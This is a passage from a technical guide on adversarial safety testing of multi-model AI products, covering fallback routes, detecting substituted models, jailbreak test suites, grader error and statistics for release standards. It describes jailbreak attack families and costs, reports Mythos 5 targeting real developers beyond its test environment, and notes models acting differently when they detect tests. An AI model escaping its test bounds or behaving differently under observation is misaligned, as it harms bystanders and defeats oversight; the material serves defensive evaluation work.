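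To test failover, developers can force an outage in a copy of the product. They should make the primary model return errors, then make it respond too slowly, then exhaust its quota, because a gateway such as Zuplo's can treat these failures differently. They should run the adversarial tests during each outage and keep running them after the primary model comes back. They can also shut down the safety classifier to see whether requests stop or go through unchecked.

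The fallback can also fail. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, Anthropic's API returns a refusal and recommends a model to try directly. An application that follows the recommendation automatically has another route to test. Testers can disable the models one at a time until none is left, and check that the application ends by showing the user a fixed message rather than looping endlessly or calling a model that isn't on the list.

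Products that run several agents at once can end up running two models at the same time. When a classifier blocks one agent's request, only that agent moves to Opus 4.8, and the others stay on Fable 5. Testing each agent separately would miss any harm that comes from the two models passing work to each other.

### Why recordings give the wrong answer for agents

Recorded answers work for testing routers on single questions, but they are unreliable for testing a switch between models partway through an agent's task. Researchers often evaluate routers by recording every model's answer to each question once, then looking up the answer of whichever model the router picks. This takes much less compute than running the models again for every test. An agent's actions, however, affect what it sees next. If a different model takes over at step ten and opens another file, the recorded step eleven no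 longer applies because it followed from the original model's action.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how badly this distorts the results. The experiment used two small Qwen models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. One model started each task. At 30% or 70% of the way through its recorded run, the experiment rebuilt the same situation in a fresh environment and let the other model continue. A control run let the original model continue from the same point. The table gives the average share of the remaining recorded steps that came before the new run first departed from the recording:

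| Switch | Steps still valid after a switch | Steps still valid with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large, late | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small, early | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small, late | 39% | 86% |

After about three-quarters of the early switches, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one. Predictions based on the recordings were also wrong about success, with failure predicted for all three switched runs that fixed the bug and success predicted for two that didn't. Always predicting failure would have been right for two of these five runs.

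Five cases are too few to show how often recordings mislead. The models fixed at most 3% of the bugs when they worked alone, and the study didn't measure safety. Still, the main problem should also apply to safety tests. Suppose the recorded primary model opens a malicious email at step twelve. The fallback might never open that email, or might open it and obey it, and the recording can't show which. Developers therefore have to test model switches in agents with live runs.

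They also need control runs. The smaller model departed from its own recording more than 90% of the time, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. A tester who saw a different outcome after one switch might blame the new model for a difference caused by chance.

### A route that nobody planned

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a route that would not have appeared on any list. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began misrouting about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers the company was preparing for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The affected users still got Sonnet 4, but on a different server configuration that produced worse answers.

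About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to return to the same server. At its peak, misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, while it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs appeared in late August and produced different symptoms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, though the fix took two more weeks to reach every host. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

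The account covers the quality of the answers but not whether they were less safe. A safety test on correctly configured servers would not have shown whether answers from the wrong ones were safe. A log of model names wouldn't have helped either, since every entry would have read "Sonnet 4". To catch such errors, developers need to log the server configuration with each answer and raise an alarm when a combination isn't on the list.

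### How outsiders can check which model answered

Anthropic could find the fault because it ran the servers, but a customer sees only the answers. The customer may also have bought access from a reseller that could make more money by substituting a cheaper model. Asking the model its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Tian found that DeepSeek's model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a system prompt could make every substitute identify itself as the model the customer had paid for.

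Statistical tests compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted source of the advertised model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the tester assumes that both sets of answers come from the same model, and rejects this only if they differ too much to be explained by chance. The test can wrongly flag a service that runs the advertised model, or miss a substitution.

The questions can be as simple as asking a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since each model has its own favourites. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked such questions repeatedly in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* and reported high detection rates across 240 pairs of models. Each check used 250 requests and cost less than five cents. A changed system prompt can also make a service fail the test, and the tester can't distinguish this from a substituted model.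 This is only partly a drawback for safety purposes, because a different prompt makes a different route.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried two older methods on services whose models they knew. LLMmap matches answers to a library of known models, and Model Equality Testing compares two sets of answers directly. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers the harder case in which only 10% of answers come from a substitute model, which is closer to an occasional fallback.

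| Test | What it had to detect | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | A different model throughout | 3% | 95% |
| Model Equality Testing | A different model throughout | 4.7% | 81% |
| *API-TAIL* | A substitute for 10% of answers, 200 requests | Up to 6.9% | 33–100% |
| LINEUP, Tian's test | A switch after the fourth turn, four later turns checked | 5.6% | 81% |

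These error rates matter most when cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 services substitute a model, Model Equality Testing would catch about 41 of them and wrongly flag about 44 honest ones, so a tester should repeat the test before accusing any service.

Substitution did not appear rare in the market that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied. Of the 24 endpoints they checked from three unofficial resellers, 11 failed the LLMmap test. At a 3% false alarm rate, fewer than one should have failed by chance, so anyone who tests a model's safety through such a reseller may be measuring a different model. The resellers' services also gave misleading safety results. Under one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Under another, one reseller's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04, while the official version scored 0.02.

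A switch in the middle of a conversation is harder to detect, because the new model imitates the old one's style. When Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 after four turns, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%. Tests that use short standard questions avoid this problem but can wrongly flag services that haven't switched models, because a long conversation also changes a model's answers to those questions. One such test flagged the real Sonnet in 28% of long conversations.

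To check an answer from a suspect service, Tian's LINEUP sends the same conversation to the official model several times and tests whether the answer stands out from the official ones. Checking four turns takes 16 requests to the official model and costs about $0.45 for Sonnet. The service can't easily recognise the check because it sees only ordinary conversation. By contrast, a simple classifier could spot 98% of test questions of several common kinds, so a dishonest reseller could send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

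All of these tests need a trusted source to compare with. Outsiders can test a reseller this way, but when a developer switches models inside its own app, they can make the comparison only if the developer also offers each model separately, with the same system prompt and settings.

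## Building and running an adversarial test suite

The test plan for 14 routes assumed that the company already had a full suite of 2,000 attempts. An adversarial test suite is a fixed set of harmful goals, attack methods, harmless requests and grading rules that testers run against a system. Most parts depend on earlier ones, so it makes sense to build them in this order:

1. Describe the attacker and what they want.
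2. List the harms by severity.
3. Write test goals for each harm.
4. Choose the families of attack.
5. Match the harmful requests with harmless ones.
6. Fix the grading rule.
7. Set a limit on attempts.

Anthropic's tests of the hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are a good example because the company described them in some detail and admitted several weaknesses.

### From the attacker to the test goals

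A description of the attacker should cover skill, money, time and access to the system. A teenager with the app might type a few dozen requests in an evening. A criminal group can write software that sends thousands of requests through the API and starts a new conversation whenever a classifier blocks one. Anthropic planned for attackers like the criminal group, who have a reason to keep trying because they can make money from cyberattacks.

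Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it wanted any remaining jailbreak to be slow and laborious enough to detect before anyone used it widely. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. An attacker with a task-specific jailbreak has to start again for the next task.

After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a list of hacking requests sorted by risk. The last column lists suggested ways for testers to use each category.

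| Category | Examples | Anthropic's aim for Fable 5 | Use in a test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems | Block | Harmful goals |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into a network to test its security | Block until it can verify who is asking | Harmful goals |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin | A separate score |
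| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, asking about old vulnerabilities | Allow | Harmless requests |

A list made for one set of classifiers will have gaps. Anthropic's hacking classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so this list would omit the fake bank email from earlier, which should be near the top of a list for a bank's chatbot. Testers should therefore start from the harm a product could do to people, then check which safeguards cover it.

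Severity also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. If a suite's severity ratings are out of date, much of the testing can go to information that anyone can look up.

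Each test goal needs a clear criterion for completion, such as a working exploit or an encrypted folder. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote tasks that included exploiting vulnerabilities, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if the stronger Fable 5 didn't complete one, the likely reason was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability. By contrast, no model that the British AI Security Institute has tested has completed "Doing Life", one of its simulated company networks, so a failure there would reveal almost nothing about a model's safeguards.

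Some of Anthropic's tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Easy tasks like this show whether the safeguards react, but they miss the greatest danger, which comes from difficult tasks that only the newest model can do. A developer can include difficult tasks too by first running them on the same model without safeguards, as Anthropic could with Mythos 5, and keeping the ones it completes.

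### Attacks, harmless requests and grading

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested four families of attack on three Claude models. Static attacks disguise a request in a fixed way, for example by encoding it. Persuasion gives the model a plausible reason to help. In iterative refinement, a second model reads each refusal and rewrites the request. Tree search does this with several versions at once and continues with the most promising. A suite for a product with tools should also include requests split into innocent-looking pieces, and instructions hidden in documents or web pages that the model will read.

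*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) uses a catalogue that sorts attacks by how they work, with 17 mechanisms in eight categories. Testers who use such a catalogue can say which mechanisms they have left out. A long list of attacks can look thorough even if most are variations on one trick.

Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject, like the bank trainer's question about fake emails. If the system refuses both, it is probably reacting to the topic. Testers should also disguise some harmless requests in the same ways as the harmful ones. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Testers would miss this if they disguised only the harmful requests.

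Researchers disagree on what counts as a successful attack. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a serious attempt to help, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. The same answers can produce three very different attack success rates, which is one reason Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published results.

Their own grading standard gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. An answer that condemned phishing and then supplied a convincing bank email would score 0 for acceptance and 2 for help. A grader who looked only at the tone or the first sentence would call it safe. In a sample of answers that every judge had called harmful, Franco found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing,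 and most of those then gave the attacker what they wanted.

The final step is to set a limit on the testers' effort. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be prevented completely, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. The limit can be set in prompts, hours or money, and should match the resources of the attacker described in the first step.

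*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. FAR.AI built software that recombines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated how much someone using it would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

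A price is easy to compare with an attacker's budget, but it depends on the attacker's software and skill. FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Running the suite

Single requests are cheap to run and easy to grade, so they are a natural place to start. Models vary between attempts, however, and an attacker can simply ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

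1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a system that resists a request once will often keep resisting it. Testers should therefore repeat the attempts and report the share of goals that an attacker achieves within one, ten and 100 of them. In Franco's tree searches on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, about half of the successes came at the first step, so even a short search can find many of the successful attacks.

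Long conversations can make an attack harder or easier to detect, and a suite of single questions would miss both effects. An attacker can spread a harmful request over many turns so that no single message looks suspicious, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation has more evidence. 10a Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers recognised the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together.

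Agents need a test environment with files, accounts and network connections. Testers can often grade an agent by what it did, such as whether it copied a secret file, rather than by what it said. The environment must also keep the agent from acting outside it. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One developer rejected the malicious code it proposed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and has searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

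Automated attackers can keep adapting at little cost. Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with anything as its attacker. In each run, it could spend up to 400 turns trying to get the target to complete one hacking task, and could break the task into smaller pieces. Human experts are slower but can invent approaches that the automated attacker wouldn't try. It makes sense to have experts look for new attacks and add them to the automated suite, which the developer can rerun after every change.

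Developers shouldn't see the whole suite. Someone who trains a model or classifier on the test requests, even by accident, can improve its score without making it safer against new requests. MLCommons, the nonprofit consortium that publishes Maple and colleagues' benchmark, therefore divides the prompts in its general safety test into a public practice set and a private official set. A company can do something similar by giving a separate team control of part of its suite.

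A test is hard to keep private if it has to run on the developer's servers. Maple and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, partly to control who kept a copy of the prompts. The outside testers who withheld their questions from Fable 5 had a similar concern. Outsiders who test a model on the developer's servers should assume that the developer could have seen their questions, and replace some of them before the next round.

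### How Fable 5's safeguards held up

Anthropic's announcement says that an outside bug bounty, which paid people for finding jailbreaks, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that most of this work was on a different model:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
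| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more on another technique | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

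In the public competition, Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5, but Anthropic had to train a new probe to read Opus 4.8's internal activations. The result is therefore good evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about Fable 5's probe. Fable 5 itself received about 2% of the attempts.

The bounty hunters also had fewer options than a determined attacker. They couldn't use the API, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. At 100 attempts an hour, many must have been quick variations. Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits in the system card but leaves them out of the announcement, which reports the 1,000 hours.

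The AI Security Institute combined manual and automated attacks with advice from hacking experts, and made more progress. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, an extended version sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task. The institute couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task from start to finish, but was still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

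The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of robustness or comparing them with its tests of other models. It had a short testing window and spent part of it adapting its methods to long agent tasks. A jailbreak within hours doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were weaker than those of a model that took longer to jailbreak. The safeguards might also fail on long tasks within a week, even though the institute did not complete those tasks in two days.

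Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's target of several days depends on what counts as breaking them. They lasted a few hours if one answer to a hacking question counts, but were still holding after two days if the attacker must reliably complete a long attack. Testers should agree on the definition before they start, so that no one can choose one to suit the results.

The automated attacker's 5% is far below its 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. But Anthropic developed this attacker while improving the classifiers, so they may be especially good at stopping it. The outside testers' results are therefore a useful check.

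### How a suite can mislead

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5's launch safeguards, and the model complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests. The AI Security Institute got past the safeguards with single requests within hours because its testers could change their approach. Anyone who had seen only the partner's result would have thought the safeguards blocked such requests.

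Franco's results show the same difference on a larger scale. Static attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 0.04% of attempts, compared with 5.02% for tree search. These rates aren't directly comparable because one tree-search attempt can involve many prompts, but a real attacker can also send more than one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues more generally that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. An attacker can study a defence before choosing a method, so testers have to do the same. The fixed part of a suite is still useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned.

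Automated graders make a lot of mistakes. In Franco's study, a fast grader flagged 6,840 answers that looked harmful during the attacks, and five models from different companies then judged them. Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of the five agreed. By that standard, fewer than half of the flagged answers were confirmed, and only 15.5% of those from iterative refinement on Opus 4.8. Using the first grader alone would have made the success rate of that attack on Opus 4.8 more than six times as high.

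The judges also disagreed. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% harmful. The ranking of the models changed with the number of votes required. Fable 5.1 did worst of the three when the rule required four votes, but Opus 4.8 did worst when it required only two. The panel reviewed only the flagged answers, so it couldn't correct cases where the first grader had passed a harmful answer as safe.

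To measure a grader's errors, people have to label a sample of answers themselves, including some that the grader passed. Let t be the true attack success rate, m the share of harmful answers that the grader misses and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose m is 10% and f is 5%. A primary model with a true rate of 1% would then have a measured rate of 5.85%, and a fallback with a true rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 22%. The fallback is 20 times worse but looks less than four times worse. False alarms distort the measured rate most when harmful answers are rare, because nearly all the answers are safe ones that the grader can wrongly flag. For well-protected routes, people should therefore check every apparent attack success.

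A model that detects signs of a test may also behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or comply because nobody appears to be at risk. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of such awareness. Because it doesn't always appear in the model's written reasoning, Anthropic also looked for signs of it in the model's internal activations. Outside testers can't inspect those activations, but they can make their tests resemble real use by surrounding the harmful request with ordinary conversation and avoiding obviously invented company names. Test awareness probably mattered less for the hacking results, because separate classifiers did much of the blocking.

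Finally, a system can score well by answering very few prompts. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the adversarial prompts and Fable 5 only 56%. Tree search succeeded less often on Fable 5, but the success rates were nearly equal among answered prompts (9.7% against 10.1%). Refusing a harmful request is the right response, so Fable 5's refusals should count in its favor. But Franco didn't test matched harmless requests, so the results don't show how often Fable 5 would refuse those too. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the model with the least harm refused far more harmless requests than usual, which suggests that this can be a real problem.

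### AILuminate, a public test suite

AILuminate is MLCommons' family of safety tests. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, it covers 12 categories of harm, and MLCommons has used it on 109 models. The basic safety test sends plain requests. The jailbreak benchmark, which reached version 1.0 in October 2026, sends each harmful request both plainly and in disguise. The increase in harmful answers is the resilience gap:

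resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Maple and colleagues chose the requests by first testing about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 models. They kept those that got a harmful answer from at least two models but a safe one from most of the others. Two reviewers then picked 24 short, clear prompts in each of 11 categories, 264 in all. They excluded requests for specialist advice, such as legal or medical questions, because the standard requires only a disclaimer for these, and someone using a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers.

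Eight downloadable models gave harmful answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, and must have averaged about zero for the five larger ones if each model counts equally. This difference matters for products with a small fallback model, although three models are too few to establish a general rule.

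Three of the larger models gave fewer harmful answers when attacked than when asked plainly. They may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. All 264 prompts are harmful, so the benchmark can't show whether a model recognises harm or just rejects odd-looking text.

The percentages don't estimate how often these models do harm in ordinary use, because the selection favoured requests that some models were known to answer badly. The graders also tended to call safe answers unsafe. This inflates both percentages but partly cancels out in the gap between them, provided the graders make similar mistakes on plain and disguised requests. The graders' error rate was still above target, so Maple and colleagues withheld the results for individual models in each category of harm. They keep the attacks secret but let authorised reviewers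 examine them.

AILuminate is better for comparing models than for approving a particular product. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that a good grade means a system presents no more risk than a set of reference models, not that it is free of risk. The jailbreak benchmark needs no access to a system's internals, so a company could run it on a whole product with its classifiers and fallbacks. But it sends one text request at a time and starts a new conversation after each answer, so it could test a safety fallback triggered by a single question but not a hand-over halfway through a conversation or an agent using tools.

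### Testing several models

In a product with several models, attacks that fail on one may work well on another. Franco used the same 7,826 harmful goals on three Claude models:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all goals | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, all goals | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks, hacking goals | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Both attacks, child-safety goals | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |

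A tester who built a suite on Fable 5 might have dropped persuasion attacks to save money, since they hardly ever worked, and the suite would then have missed one of Fable 5.1's main weaknesses. Franco used a different attacking model on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase in successful persuasion attacks, but probably not all of it, because Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under tree search.

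The hacking row matters most for a routed product. Fable 5 almost never gave harmful help with hacking, but Opus 4.8, its fallback for hacking requests, did worst of the three models. Some of Fable 5's many empty answers may have been classifier blocks, and a product with the fallback switched on would have sent those requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's 0.28% therefore can't be used as the attack success rate for such a product.

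Testers should run a separate adaptive attack on each model, with the same budget for each. They should then try every attack that worked on all the other models, both directly and through the product's normal entry point. If the search takes thousands of prompts to find 30 working attacks across four models, trying each one on the other three adds only 90 combinations of attack and model. An attack that fails on another model may still work after some changes. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its Firefox attack from an earlier version of the safeguards to the version Anthropic launched.

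When comparing models in a benchmark, Maple and colleagues normally exclude any model they used to develop an attack, because it would be at an unfair disadvantage. A developer preparing a release needs to know how each of its models performs against the attack that works best on it, even if that makes the comparison between models unfair. A real attacker may find out which model is answering and choose an attack to match.

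The expected answers can also differ between models. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 do some vulnerability discovery that it blocked on Fable 5. A suite that kept the old labels would count permitted answers as successful attacks. Testers therefore have to review the goals and harmless requests as well as the attacks whenever a model or its safeguards change.

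## Writing a minimum safety standard that can be tested

Once a company has run its test suite on every route, it has to decide which attack success rates are low enough. People who decide this after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, can convince themselves that almost any rate is acceptable. A minimum safety standard is a written level of safety, set before the results are known and specified with its measure and test, below which the company may not release the system.

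Companies publish several other kinds of statement that look similar:

| Kind of statement | Example | Why it can't settle a release |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant should never help criminals | No particular result counts as missing it |
| Benchmark score | The assistant gave harmful answers to 3% of test requests | Nobody has fixed which score is too high |
| Capability threshold | The model can write working attacks on well-defended software | It describes what the model can do, not what an attacker can get from the product |
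| Safeguard requirement | A safety classifier checks every request | The classifier can be in place and still miss attacks |
| Minimum safety standard | Attackers get working attack code in fewer than 1% of attempts on any route, or the company doesn't release | It can, once the company has specified the test |

AI developers rely mostly on capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that such a threshold is a proxy for risk, because it leaves out how likely and how severe the harm is. Older industries set numerical limits on the risk itself. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

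*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts something similar for hacking by converting companies' capability thresholds into expected harm per year. The inputs are illustrative guesses, and the paper doesn't propose the result as a rule for releases. Nobody can yet calculate deaths per chatbot-year with any confidence, but a company can measure the rate of harmful answers under a specified attack, which is a less ambitious measure.

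### The parts of a standard

A testable standard has to specify seven things:

1. The harm, described precisely enough that two graders would usually agree on whether it happened.
2. The routes covered, including the fallbacks.
3. The test, meaning the goals, attack methods, grading rule and version of the suite.
4. The attack budget, in prompts, hours or money per attempt.
5. The limit, such as 1% of attempts.
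6. The confidence with which the results must support the limit, such as 95%.
7. The over-refusal allowed, because a system that does nothing is, in the words of Maple and colleagues, "vacuously safe".

The attack budget is easy to leave out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of a harmful prompt that works 1% of the time but has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One tester could correctly report 1% and another 98% for the same system.

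Published policies are often much vaguer than this list. OpenAI's 2025 framework for severe risks required highly capable models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such policies, found that this wording left the level of protection vague, and it found no numerical threshold for security controls. Two honest people could disagree about whether the same test results showed that the safeguards were sufficient.

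Here is how the company with 14 reachable routes might rewrite that sentence for one harm, ransomware:

> An automated attacker gets up to 50 prompts per attempt to obtain working ransomware, meaning ransomware that encrypts the files in a test folder. Its success rate must be below 1% on every reachable route. The attacker's goals come from the private part of the current suite, and people check every apparent success. The whole product must refuse or downgrade fewer than 5% of matched harmless requests. The company releases the product only if the results support both limits with 95% confidence.

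A route would pass if none of 300 independent attack attempts succeeded. The product would pass the over-refusal test if it refused or downgraded at most 4 of 200 harmless requests. The whole test takes 4,200 attack attempts and up to 210,000 prompts.

The new version covers much less than the old one. It doesn't cover biological weapons or password theft, so the company would need a similar paragraph for each serious harm. The company also has to use its judgement to choose the 1% figure, because no statistical method can determine it. But now that the figure is stated, anyone who disagrees with it can argue for a different one.

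### How many tests are enough

Ten clean runs in a row may sound reassuring. According to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), they leave open a true failure rate of up to 25.9%. If a system fails at rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Unless n is very small, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 tests puts the rate below about 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 2,995 and also applies the formula to AdvBench, whose 520 prompts can at best show a rate below 0.57%. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

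A developer with four models may want 95% confidence in all four results together. The simplest way is to divide the permitted 5% error equally, so that each model gets 1.25%:

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests for one model | Clean tests for each of four models, with 95% confidence in all four together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 440 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 44,000 |

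The larger numbers of tests aren't always necessary. If the company releases the product only when all four models pass, a model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of being released with the smaller number of tests, so 300 attempts per route are enough in the ransomware standard. The larger numbers matter if the company tests four models and keeps whichever ones pass. If all four are slightly over the limit, the chance that at least one passes the smaller number of tests by luck is about 19%.

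A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail a test of 3,000 attempts about 78% of the time. Allowing up to ten failures in 17,000 attempts gives the same assurance about the 0.1% limit and would pass this model about three times in four. The company has to choose the plan before testing starts. If it restarts the test after each failure until it gets a clean run, the 95% assurance no longer holds.

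Testers often mistake the pass rate they observe for the system's true pass rate. Suppose a company requires a 95% pass rate, as the software pipeline in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) does for safety, and a system passes 190 of 200 tests. That is exactly 95%, but at the usual confidence level the true pass rate could be as low as 91.7%. A system with a true pass rate of 93% would pass at least 190 tests about one time in six. To show at the same confidence level that its true pass rate is at least 95%, the system would have to pass at least 196 of the 200.

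For rare failures, a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of a fixed list of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much. But if the campaign would break acceptable models 85% of the time, not breaking the model raises the odds by only 50%.

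Her percentages are invented. To get real ones, testers would have to run the same campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, such as the product's own model with its safeguards off, and on a model they consider acceptable. The campaign counts as one test, even if the attacker sent hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depended on the answers to earlier ones.

### Attacks built from the same templates

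All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Testers usually produce thousands of attacks by putting different requests into a few templates, such as the play about a con man. If a model recognises that template, it will probably refuse most of the requests in it, so the hundredth refusal provides much less information than the first.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. Let m be the number of tests per template and ρ (rho) the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones:

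effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose that testers make 3,000 attacks from 30 templates, 100 from each, and see no failures:

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | Failure rate they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a slight correlation makes the result about eleven times weaker. Kaur warns that using the effective number in the earlier formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a model that accounts for the grouping directly. If there were no failures, the results are all the same, so testers can't use them to estimate the correlation. They need an estimate from somewhere else, perhaps from a weaker model that failed some of the same tests.

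Repeating a prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported four prompts for which the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that a failure rate per prompt can be estimated from these results, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated because the company didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A standard should therefore state whether its limit applies to prompts, answers or whole attempts.

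### Rates on a test and rates in use

Suppose a fallback passes 3,000 varied and independent tests, all in English, but gives harmful answers to half of the harmful requests it receives in Welsh. If a tenth of real harmful requests are in Welsh, it fails on at least 5% of all real harmful requests, 50 times the 0.1% limit it seemed to meet. More English tests wouldn't reveal this, because passing every test puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kinds of request the testers sampled.

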